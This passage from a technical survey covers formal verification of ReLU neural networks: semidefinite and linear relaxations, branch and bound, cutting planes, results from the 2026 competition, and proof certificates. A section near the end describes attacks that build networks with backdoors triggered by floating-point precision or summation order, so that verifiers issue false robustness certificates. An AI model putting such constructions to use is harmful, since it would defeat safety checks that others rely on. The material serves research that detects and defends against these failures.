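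For example, the usual slopes for −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc centred at zero are −½ in both coordinates. The linear bound needs a constant of −1 to hold on the surrounding square, but −√2/2 is enough on the disc. Using the disc constant raises the bound's minimum over the disc from −1.71 to −1.41, the function's true minimum. With n neurons, the constants are −n/2 and −√n/2, so the improvement reaches the full factor of √n. Chiu and colleagues prove that for a ball centred at zero, the formula with the best λ gives the highest valid constant for any slopes.

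For each later layer, the verifier requires a new ball around the pre-activation values. Multiplying the radius by ‖W‖ at every layer gives a valid ball, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two points and the weight matrix W increases it by at most a factor of ‖W‖. This works well if the norms are small, and Chiu and colleagues trained all their test networks to keep them small.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and ρ = 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images in an average of 73 seconds each. α-CROWN certified 2.5%, and adding branch and bound raised this to only 5%. Bounding the change in output by the product of the layers' norms certified 47.5%, so the training accounts for much of SDP-CROWN's result. PGD found no adversarial example for 72.5% of the images. On a small MNIST network, the only one where a full semidefinite relaxation was practical, that relaxation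 certified 53% and SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%.

#### Geometric and functional loss

Training a network to have small norms lowers its accuracy. One MNIST architecture reached 87.5% accuracy with this training and 98.5% without it. In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues published affine-image SDP-CROWN, which also works on networks without small norms. Their paper separates two sources of looseness.

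Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of pre-activation values with a larger set. α-CROWN uses a box, and the original SDP-CROWN intersects the box with an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. But a weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. Suppose x lies in the unit disc and

z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂.

The values z₁ and z₂ never differ by more than 0.2, but SDP-CROWN encloses them in a disc of radius √2, where they can differ by 2.

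Functional loss occurs when the linear bound is not the best one for the chosen set. α-CROWN has no functional loss on its box, since its best slopes give the exact minimum there. SDP-CROWN uses a smaller set but takes its slopes from the same family as α-CROWN, which can be a poor choice when the ellipsoid is not centred at zero. The new method therefore optimises the slopes g freely.

#### Affine images and diagonal dominance

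To reduce the geometric loss, the new method keeps the tilted set itself, {Wx + b}, where x ranges over an ellipsoid around the previous layer's outputs. For the first layer, this is exactly the set of pre-activation values. The multipliers λⱼ on the quadratic ReLU constraints then contribute a term uᵀMu, where u ranges over the unit ball,

M = D Wᵀ diag(λ) W D,

and D is the diagonal matrix of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The verifier needs a number σ that this term cannot exceed, and a smaller σ gives a tighter bound. The best σ is the largest eigenvalue of M, but enforcing this exactly at every step would take too much computation.

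The original SDP-CROWN uses σ = ‖WD‖² · max λⱼ, which ignores how the individual multipliers interact with the weights. The new method uses

σ = max over i of Mᵢᵢ + Σ (tⱼ/tᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|,

where the sum runs over j ≠ i and the scales tᵢ are any positive numbers. (If the maximum is negative, σ is 0.) This makes σI − M diagonally dominant after rescaling, where I is the identity matrix, so σ is at least the largest eigenvalue. For the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), equal scales give σ = 5. Setting t₂/t₁ to about 0.30 gives 4.30, which is the largest eigenvalue. The verifier optimises the scales along with the slopes and multipliers.

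Convolutions keep this calculation manageable because they make M sparse. The entry Mᵢⱼ can be nonzero only if inputs i and j appear together in some filter window. For a k-by-k filter, j must therefore lie in a neighbourhood of i that is 2k − 1 pixels wide. With a 4-by-4 filter on a CIFAR-10 image, each row of M has at most 147 nonzero entries out of 3,072, and the graphics processor computes only those.

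The next table gives certified accuracy on five small convolutional networks trained without any limit on their norms. Each has two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Network and training | ρ | No attack found | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.15 | 98% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
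| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

The affine-image method improves on the original SDP-CROWN by 17 to 57.5 percentage points, or by 27 to 63.5 with branch and bound. α-CROWN certified at most 5% of images on any of these networks. The affine-image method averaged 4 to 25 seconds per image without branch and bound.

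In these tests, the verifier kept the tilted set only for the first layer. Any error in one layer's ellipsoid carries over to the next, so the benefit may be smaller in deep networks. The gains were 2 to 11.5 points on the networks with small norms, where the propagated ball was already nearly tight. The method currently supports only ReLU networks.

### Requiring products to be non-negative

A semidefinite program can allow P[xy] to be negative even when x and y are both non-negative. The doubly non-negative relaxation prevents this by requiring every entry of the matrix to be non-negative. It represents each neuron by y and y − z, which are never negative, and adds a non-negative slack variable for each inequality. For m, this lowers the bound from 1.21 to about 1.07.

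The relaxation becomes exact under an even stronger condition, that P = BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries. But just testing whether a matrix meets this condition is NP-hard.

*(DNN)²*, from August 2026, replaces the large matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This greatly reduces the number of variables but makes the problem nonconvex. A solver may stop at a local minimum above the relaxation's true minimum, and that value is not a valid lower bound on the margin. To prove that a minimum is global, the method searches for multipliers that maximise the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from them. The search is needed because many sets of multipliers can fit the same solution, and one set can fail the test even when the minimum is global. If the maximised eigenvalue is non-negative, the minimum is global.

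The method matched the exact mixed-integer answer in 95% of queries on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. It also stayed tight in most tests on somewhat wider and deeper networks, all with two inputs and random weights. These results do not show whether the relaxation is usually exact on trained image classifiers. Searching for a proof still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original relaxation. In a separate timing test, an interior-point solver ran out of memory on the full relaxation for a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons.

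## Relaxation bounds inside branch and bound

A verifier that cannot prove a property with one relaxation can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each case separately, and splits the undecided cases again. The three best verifiers in VNN-COMP 2026 all use this method, with bounds from relaxations like those described so far.

### Splitting an unstable neuron

An unstable neuron with pre-activation value z outputs z when z ≥ 0 and 0 when z ≤ 0. Both cases are linear, so neither needs a triangle relaxation for this neuron. For m = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the first case gives m = x₁ and the second gives m = x₂. Neither exceeds 1 on the unit square, so a single split lowers the upper bound on m from 1.5 to its true maximum of 1.

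In the search De Palma and colleagues describe, the verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin and looks for a point where the margin is zero or negative. If neither settles the question, it splits a neuron and bounds both cases. It closes every case whose lower bound is positive and keeps splitting the others. The smallest lower bound over all current cases is always valid for the whole problem, so a search that stops early still works as an incomplete verifier.

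Once the search has split every unstable neuron, each case is a linear program with no relaxation, so its minimum is exact and the method is complete. With q unstable neurons there are up to 2^q cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and more than 10^90 for 300. The search is practical only if most cases close after a few splits.

A verifier can also split the input set by halving the range of one input. This shrinks the triangles without removing them. Cutting the unit square into four smaller squares lowers the bound on m only to 1.25. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark. Image networks have thousands of inputs, so their verifiers usually split neurons instead.

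### Why a loose bound can win

The running time of the search is the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. Ten more levels of splitting multiply the number of cases by at most 1,024, so a bound that takes 1,000 times as long to compute has to save about ten levels to match the total running time of the faster bound. Splitting also tightens the faster bound, because each split removes a triangle.

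Cheap bounds also suit graphics processors, which can compute hundreds of them at once, as the solvers for Lagrangian decomposition did.

A bound can still be so loose that some cases never close and the search grows exponentially. In the experiment with Active Set described earlier, the tighter relaxation needed far fewer cases, but each took about three times as long, so verification time only halved.

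### β-CROWN

Linear bound propagation takes little compute, but in its basic form it uses only part of the information in a split. It replaces the neuron's output with z or 0, then minimises the final linear function over the entire input set, including inputs that belong to the other case.

An example is the function g = ReLU(z) − ¼z, where z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. In the on case, g becomes ¾z, whose minimum over the whole square is −¾. In the off case, it becomes −¼z, whose minimum is −¼. The best slope gave a bound of 0 before the split, so splitting has made the bound worse. It has also made the method incomplete, because if the margin is g + ½, the on case has a bound of −¼ and stays open with nothing left to split.

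Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the missing constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the on case, −βz is never positive, so adding it to the function cannot raise the minimum over that case:

¾z − βz = (¾ − β)z, with minimum −|¾ − β| over the square.

At β = 0 this is the old bound of −¾, and at β = ¾ it is 0. In the off case the added term is +βz and the bound becomes −|β − ¼|, which rises from −¼ at β = 0 to 0 at β = ¼, so the best bound in each case now equals the exact minimum.

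In the dual network's notation, the backward pass assigns ν = ν̂ + β instead of ν̂ to a neuron split to its on case, and ν = −β instead of 0 to one split to its off case. The rest of the pass is unchanged. Gradient ascent adjusts the β's together with the slopes α and resets any negative β to zero. By weak duality, every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints.

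The multipliers also expose cases that contain no inputs. Suppose the search requires both x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ − x₁ − ½ ≥ 0. Giving both constraints the same multiplier β adds

−β(x₁ − x₂) − β(x₂ − x₁ − ½) = β/2

to the function. The bound grows without limit as β increases, and the verifier closes the case as soon as the bound is positive. Without the multipliers, bound propagation would keep splitting many of these empty cases unless it ran a costly separate check.

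Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound was up to 1,000 times faster with β-CROWN than with a linear-programming solver on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems. They also certified more images than a semidefinite method, in about a thousandth of the time.

### Cutting planes

A split constraint involves one neuron. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that can involve any neurons in the network. It holds for every exact solution of the mixed-integer encoding but excludes some points that the relaxation allows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extend the backward pass to cuts of the form

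Σ (h·z + p·a + r·δ) ≤ d,

where the sum runs over the hidden layers, z and a are the neurons' pre-activation values and outputs, and δ contains the on/off switches of the mixed-integer encoding. Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds its coefficients to those that the backward pass already carries.

For m, write a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = x₂. The inequality y ≤ 1 − x₂ from the hull of one neuron and its inputs becomes the cut a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. With a multiplier β between 0 and 1, the function to maximise is

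(1 − β)(a₁ + a₂) + β.

The triangle bound on a₁ + a₂ is 1.5, so this is at most 1.5 − β/2. Raising β from 0 to 1 lowers the bound from 1.5 to 1.

To find useful cuts, Zhang and colleagues run a general mixed-integer solver on the CPU with its own splitting switched off, and pass its cuts to the bound propagation running on the GPU. They had noticed that such a solver could quickly solve some instances on which fast verifiers timed out, sometimes without any splitting, because it generates strong cuts. Many of these cuts involve the switches δ, which earlier bound propagation methods had eliminated. Their verifier, GCP-CROWN, was the first to solve every instance of the oval20 benchmark, taking under five seconds per instance on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the winner of the 2021 competition.

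*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) obtains cuts from the search itself, in a method called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has closed the case in which neurons A and B are both on. No counterexample can then have both of them on, so the rest of the search may assume

δ_A + δ_B ≤ 1.

A cut derived from a closed branch is useful only if it involves fewer splits than the full list that led to that branch. Every other branch already differs from the full list in at least one split, so a cut on the whole list would not tighten any of them. But if the proof needed only two of ten splits, a cut on those two can tighten many other branches. BICCOS does not need a mixed-integer solver to generate its cuts and can handle benchmarks that earlier cutting-plane methods could not.

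### Clipping the input set

β-CROWN could in principle recompute every hidden neuron's limits l and u for each case. This takes so long that most implementations compute them once, before the first split, and then keep them. The triangles of the remaining unstable neurons thus stay as large as they were at the start, even deep in the search.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, update the limits with little extra computation. Bound propagation has already produced linear bounds on each hidden neuron in terms of the input. These turn a split into a constraint on the input: if a case requires z ≥ 0, then the linear upper bound on z must be at least 0 as well. To improve another neuron's lower limit, the verifier minimises its linear lower bound v·x + c over the box, subject to one such constraint w·x + h ≤ 0. The dual has a single multiplier:

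D(β) = (v + βw)·x̂ − Σ εᵢ|vᵢ + βwᵢ| + c + βh.

Here εᵢ is half the width of the box in coordinate i. D is concave and piecewise linear, with breakpoints at β = −vᵢ/wᵢ. The verifier sorts these breakpoints and picks the one where D stops increasing, which gives the exact optimum without gradient steps. With several constraints, it updates one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues call this complete clipping. One round took 0.0028 seconds and was about as accurate as Gurobi limited to ten iterations, which took 2.47 seconds.

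Relaxed clipping takes even less computation. It replaces the input box with a smaller box that contains every point satisfying the constraint, then re-evaluates all the stored linear bounds on it. The constraint can also come from the property, as in Planet's proof that m stays below 1.2 on the unit square. There, the first triangle bound implies that a counterexample needs x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.4. Since neither input can exceed 1, relaxed clipping raises both lower limits to 0.4. On the remaining square, the triangle bound is 1.3. A second round raises both lower limits to 0.8 and lowers the bound to 1.1, which proves the property without splitting.

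Relaxed clipping can also leave the box unchanged. It would do so in the on case of g, because the smallest box containing every point of the unit square with x₁ ≥ x₂ is the square itself. Complete clipping finds β = ¾ and the exact minimum in this case.

Zhou and colleagues first tested clipping on problems that verifiers solve by splitting inputs. The table shows the total number of cases and the time for the instances each version verified. "Lyapunov" is a benchmark on the stability of neural controllers, and "computer systems" refers to networks that perform tasks such as database indexing. The relaxed version here clips each case after splitting it.

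| Method | Lyapunov | ACAS Xu | Computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million (115 s) | 7.2 million (281 s) | 4.4 million (1,581 s) |
| Relaxed clipping | 66.4 million (98 s) | 2.6 million (150 s) | 2.3 million (1,166 s) |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million (84 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping always needs the fewest cases, but it is the fastest version only on the Lyapunov problems, where it removes 96% of the cases. On the computer-systems networks, it saves few cases beyond relaxed clipping and takes more than twice as long.

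Tighter bounds mattered more on the hardest control problem, a larger version of a quadrotor benchmark. Verification reached the three-day time limit both without clipping and with relaxed clipping, but finished in 29 hours with complete clipping.

The next table compares neuron-splitting methods by the number of properties they proved. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are residual networks with 17 or more convolutional layers.

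| Method | oval22 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 | 119 | 135 |
| GCP-CROWN with solver cuts | 25 | no result | no result |
| BICCOS | 25 | 121 | 138 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 22 | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27 | 131 | 144 |
| Upper limit | 29 | 168 | 157 |

Cuts help most on the small oval22 networks, and clipping helps more on the larger ones. Even the best combination leaves 37 of the 168 possible CIFAR-100 properties unproved.

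### Choosing the neuron to split

The first split can settle both resulting cases at once if it is chosen well, but it doubles the work without any benefit if it is chosen poorly. BaBSR, a widely used rule, uses quantities already available to estimate how much each split would raise the bound, and picks the split with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB), from De Palma and colleagues, uses such estimates to shortlist splits, computes actual bounds for the cases each would create, and picks the split that improves the bound most.

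*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, March 2026) introduces a branching rule based on the point where the proof failed. The backward pass ends in a linear function of the input, and the corner of the input box that minimises it is easy to find. If running the network on this corner reveals no real violation, the corner is a spurious counterexample, and the relaxation error at that input blocks the proof.

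The rule then measures, for each unstable neuron, the gap between the upper line and the true ReLU at this input. Suppose one neuron has limits −2 and 18 and another has limits −4 and 4. A rule based on width would split the first. But if their values at the spurious counterexample are 8 and 0, the gaps are 1 and 2, so splitting the second removes twice as much error.

The final score is the gap multiplied by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass. Neurons with positive coefficients score zero because they use the lower line, whose slope the verifier can already adjust. In the running example g, the ReLU has a positive coefficient, and the right slope gives the exact bound without a split. In m, the error comes from the upper line, which does not depend on the lower line's slope.

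Li and colleagues tested the rule inside α,β-CROWN. The table gives the mean number of splits per property and the mean time.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
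| MNIST | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

A few hard properties dominate these means. On the deep network, the median number of splits was 1 with BaBSR and 0 with the new rule, so the fall in the mean from 1,699 to 8 is not representative of a typical property. On the wide network, the new rule was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of properties but had the worse mean. FSB needed the fewest splits on all four networks and was fastest on three. The exception was the deep network, where there was almost nothing to search and FSB's trial bounds took more time than they saved.

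The chosen rule, which ignores the lower-line error, needed 578 splits on the base network. A version that also counted this error needed 43,855 on the same properties.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP shows how these techniques perform together under a common time limit. Ladner and colleagues report 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in the regular track, and six more with 245 instances in an extended track. Tools get no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get proportionally less, so the highest possible total in the regular track is 2,400. This scaling keeps one benchmark of 1,080 small text classification problems, almost a third of all instances, from deciding the ranking.

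| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Violations found | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

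α,β-CROWN, which combines β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, solved 94% of the instances. Vibecheck, a newcomer, solved 92%. Its team built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it includes slope optimisation and its own branch and bound for graphics processors. NeuralSAT would have finished third without the penalties for wrong answers.

SuperSimple is a minimal baseline that runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough measure of what the search contributes. SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. The comparison somewhat favours branch and bound, because several benchmarks leave out properties that CROWN alone can prove.

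In 2025, α,β-CROWN also came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition ranked seven tools that year, on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, compared with 13 tools in 2026. The points per instance stayed the same, but total scores are not comparable between the two years because the set of benchmarks grew. In 2026 the organisers also introduced stricter checks on counterexamples and a specification language that can describe properties of several networks at once.

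### Networks still out of reach

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the competition's largest network, although some of these properties allow changes to only a few pixels. Yet on a Lyapunov benchmark with a network of only 275 parameters, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, while no other tool solved more than nine.

Some queries remain hard to decide even on networks trained to be certifiable. In Ladner and colleagues' tests of the six MTL-IBP networks described earlier, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds. Almost half of these came from the wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. The competition included 60 queries from this experiment that were chosen to be hard, with an average time limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16.

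Verifiers still cannot solve every instance for deep residual networks with a few million parameters. With a limit of 100 seconds per instance, the best tools solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 89% of the TinyImageNet instances. Networks trained only against attacks are even harder to verify, as earlier sections described.

Other architectures use nonlinear operations that are harder to relax than a ReLU. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, which makes them far smaller than any in ordinary use. At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN verified 123 of 200 instances and Vibecheck verified 111. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark contains almost no known violations, so an unsound verifier could easily go undetected. On traffic-sign classifiers whose weights and activations are restricted to −1 and 1, α,β-CROWN found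 36 violations in 45 instances, and no tool proved any property.

The regular track has no benchmark that verifies a language model. The closest is the text classification benchmark, in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifiers analyse only the classifier that takes those numbers as input, a small network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

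## Rounding errors and software faults in certificates

Weak duality and the other arguments behind a certificate rely on exact real arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation, both when verifying a network and when running it. Rounding in the verifier can push the computed bound above the true minimum p*. Even if the bound is correct for the exact network, the program that runs the network may compute a slightly different margin. Programming mistakes can also produce false certificates.

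### How rounding changes the sign of a margin

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits after each operation. Let the correct class's logit be 10 + 0.04 + 0.04 and the rival's be 10 + 0.06, so the exact margin is 0.02. Adding from left to right, the computer rounds 10.04 to 10.0 twice, and it rounds the rival's 10.06 to 10.1. The computed margin is −0.1, and the network picks the wrong class. If it adds the two small terms first, it rounds the correct class's 10.08 to 10.1, and the computed margin is 0.

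Single-precision arithmetic, the usual choice for neural networks, rounds to about seven significant digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of additions, which affects rounding, depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run.

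So the earlier claim that a network with margin g + t is robust however small t is holds only in exact arithmetic.

### Attacks on certified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for misclassified images within input sets that a verifier had certified as robust. They tested networks trained against PGD, using MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They dimmed a certified image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find a point in the input set with a margin close to zero, and changed that point by random amounts of around 0.0000002 per pixel until the program running the network misclassified it.

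They tried the attack on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five implementations of convolution. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method that was the most prone to rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the successes.

These images were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so the success rate is weak evidence about ordinary certified images. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

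A loose relaxation gives some accidental protection against rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. This protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which a neuron u is always zero in exact arithmetic, and set the two logits to u and 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified the network, but rounding errors could raise u above 10⁻⁷ and change the prediction. Multiplying both logits by 10⁷ would make them look normal.

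In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed an attack that uses a network built to exploit numerical weaknesses in mixed-integer solvers. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, MIPVerify and two other verifiers that use optimisation solvers gave wrong results, but those based purely on bound propagation did not.

#### Backdoors that depend on the computer

Szász and colleagues then built networks that cause bound propagation to give false certificates too. They added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and whose output switches on a backdoor that makes the network misclassify. One such network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another network had a backdoor that depended on the order of additions. On the same GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a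 time.

The researchers tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and DeepPoly, in ten configurations. All detected this order-dependent backdoor but missed the one triggered by a change of precision. They also missed a harder order-dependent backdoor, although none of the eight computing environments in the study triggered it.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. More accurate arithmetic in the verifier does not make it practically sound, because it only describes the exact network better. The risk is greatest when the network comes from an untrusted source, because it could contain a neuron designed to amplify rounding errors. An ordinary network has no such neuron, so its outputs should vary far less.

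### Bounds that allow for rounding

Outward rounding makes a computed bound safe by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the three-digit example, it gives a lower limit of 10.0 on the correct logit and an upper limit of 10.1 on the rival logit. The lower bound on the margin is therefore −0.1, so the verifier issues no certificate. Jia and Rinard note that DeepZ and DeepPoly already account for rounding this way, and Ladner and colleagues list floating-point soundness on CPUs as a feature of PyRAT.

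Outward rounding covers the deployed network only if the verifier uses the same precision and adds the terms in the same order. For example, adding 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ is exact at every step in single precision, so interval arithmetic returns exactly 512. But a program that adds 2²⁴ first, then the ones, then −2²⁴ loses each 1 to rounding and returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that two natural rules, adding the numbers in decreasing order or in decreasing order of absolute value, can both miss the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

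A verifier can use a looser bound from numerical analysis instead of searching for the worst summation order. If nothing overflows, the rounding error from adding n numbers in single precision, in any order, is at most about (n − 1)·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For the example with 512 ones, the bound is about 1,026, so the range of possible results includes 0. The bound is much smaller for ordinary weights, but later layers can amplify the error. The bound also does not apply directly to methods such as Winograd convolution, which replace the plain sum with other operations.

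A simpler remedy is to verify at ε = 0.1 and claim robustness only at 0.09999, or to require a margin above some small threshold. Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary allowance guarantees nothing, because a network can amplify rounding errors. The threshold therefore has to come from a proven bound on the error.

Exact rational arithmetic removes rounding errors from the verifier, but it is slow, and its results apply only to a network that also runs without rounding errors. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁. If s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact value. Networks with weights and activations of −1 and 1, such as the competition's traffic-sign classifiers, are an extreme case of this restriction, but they can be hard to verify for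 other reasons.

### Multipliers as a certificate

Duality separates finding a bound from checking it. Any admissible multipliers give a valid bound, so the search for good ones can use fast, inaccurate arithmetic on a graphics processor. A small separate program can then evaluate the bound once, using arithmetic that accounts for rounding errors, so the result's validity does not depend on the solver being correct.

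Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes all the linear constraints as Av ≤ b, where v contains the inputs and neuron values. To prove that c·v ≤ τ, the solver supplies a vector y of rational multipliers, and the checker tests three conditions in exact arithmetic:

y ≥ 0,  yᵀA = cᵀ,  yᵀb ≤ τ.

For the maximum of m = x₂ + a, where a is the ReLU's output, three constraints of the triangle program are enough:

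2a − x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1,  x₁ ≤ 1,  x₂ ≤ 1.

Multiplying each by ½ and adding gives a + x₂ ≤ 1.5, the program's optimum. Anyone can check this without solving a linear program.

Suppose the solver returns 0.49 instead of ½ for the first multiplier. The weighted sum is now 0.98a + 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂ ≤ 1.49. The objective minus the left side is 0.02a − 0.01x₁ + 0.01x₂, which is at most 0.03 because all three variables lie between 0 and 1. The checker can add 0.03 to 1.49 to get a valid bound of 1.52. Linear bound propagation needs no such correction if the certificate consists of the slopes α and the split multipliers β. The checker confirms that each α is between 0 and 1 and each β is nonnegative, then repeats the backward pass with outward rounding.

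A similar certificate shows that a case in branch and bound contains no inputs. It consists of multipliers y ≥ 0 with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0, so that the weighted constraints add up to a contradiction. The earlier empty case required x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ −½, which add up to 0 ≤ −½. Gokavarapu proves that such a certificate needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, where d is the number of variables. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), checking time grows linearly with the number of nonzero entries in A and the size of the rational numbers.

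A complete proof must also justify every bound l and u used in the triangle relaxations and, after branch and bound, include a certificate for every closed case, so it can be very large. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that a method guaranteeing short proofs for all true properties would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### Verifiers that produce proofs

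That 2022 paper added proof production to the verifier Marabou. The proof is a tree of cases, and the checker goes through it, computing linear combinations without division. If rounding errors in the verifier have made part of a proof invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning, even though the property may be true.

The checker must be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that verifying a mature verifier directly is close to infeasible, and describes the alternative, a simpler checker that researchers have formally proved correct.

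Other work makes proofs smaller or easier to share:

- *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unused steps, which shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.
- *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proves the property on a smaller network and separately proves that this network's outputs cover the original's.
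- Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, combine Marabou with a proof-producing logic solver and write the proofs in a standard format, so that an independent program can check them. Most, though not all, of the proofs were valid.

#### Bound propagation inside a proof checker

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) defines networks, interval bounds and CROWN-style bounds inside the proof checker Lean. An external solver can supply pre-activation bounds, slopes and split multipliers, and Lean repeats the calculation layer by layer. This also addresses mistakes in converting a network between file formats. For example, a wrong padding rule can produce a certificate that is valid, but for a different network from the one in use.

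The tests were small. On 30 properties of MNIST networks, Lean's own version of CROWN proved six, while α-CROWN running outside Lean found bounds sufficient to prove 13. In another test, Lean certified 318 of 360 digit images, but the classifier was linear and so needed no relaxation.

The MNIST test still relied on assumptions about rounding, because it used the computer's fast floating-point arithmetic, which proofs in Lean cannot cover. TorchLean also includes an exact model of single-precision arithmetic, with proofs that its interval operations are sound. One step of designing a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary software.

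In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (November 2026), Davis, Sha and colleagues formally verified the part of a verifier that divides up the input set, proving that it always terminates and is correct. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that analyse each piece.

### Hidden counterexamples

Competitions usually detect a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, so an error can go unnoticed if no tool finds one. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property in a vision transformer benchmark. No tool had found a counterexample, and the organisers established only later that the results were unsound.

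Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created test problems with known counterexamples, so a verifier that claims to prove robustness on any of them must be wrong. For each problem, they chose a random point near the edge of the input set and trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin, while training it against PGD everywhere else. They kept only the counterexamples that a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and a second suite of attacks both failed to find, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks.

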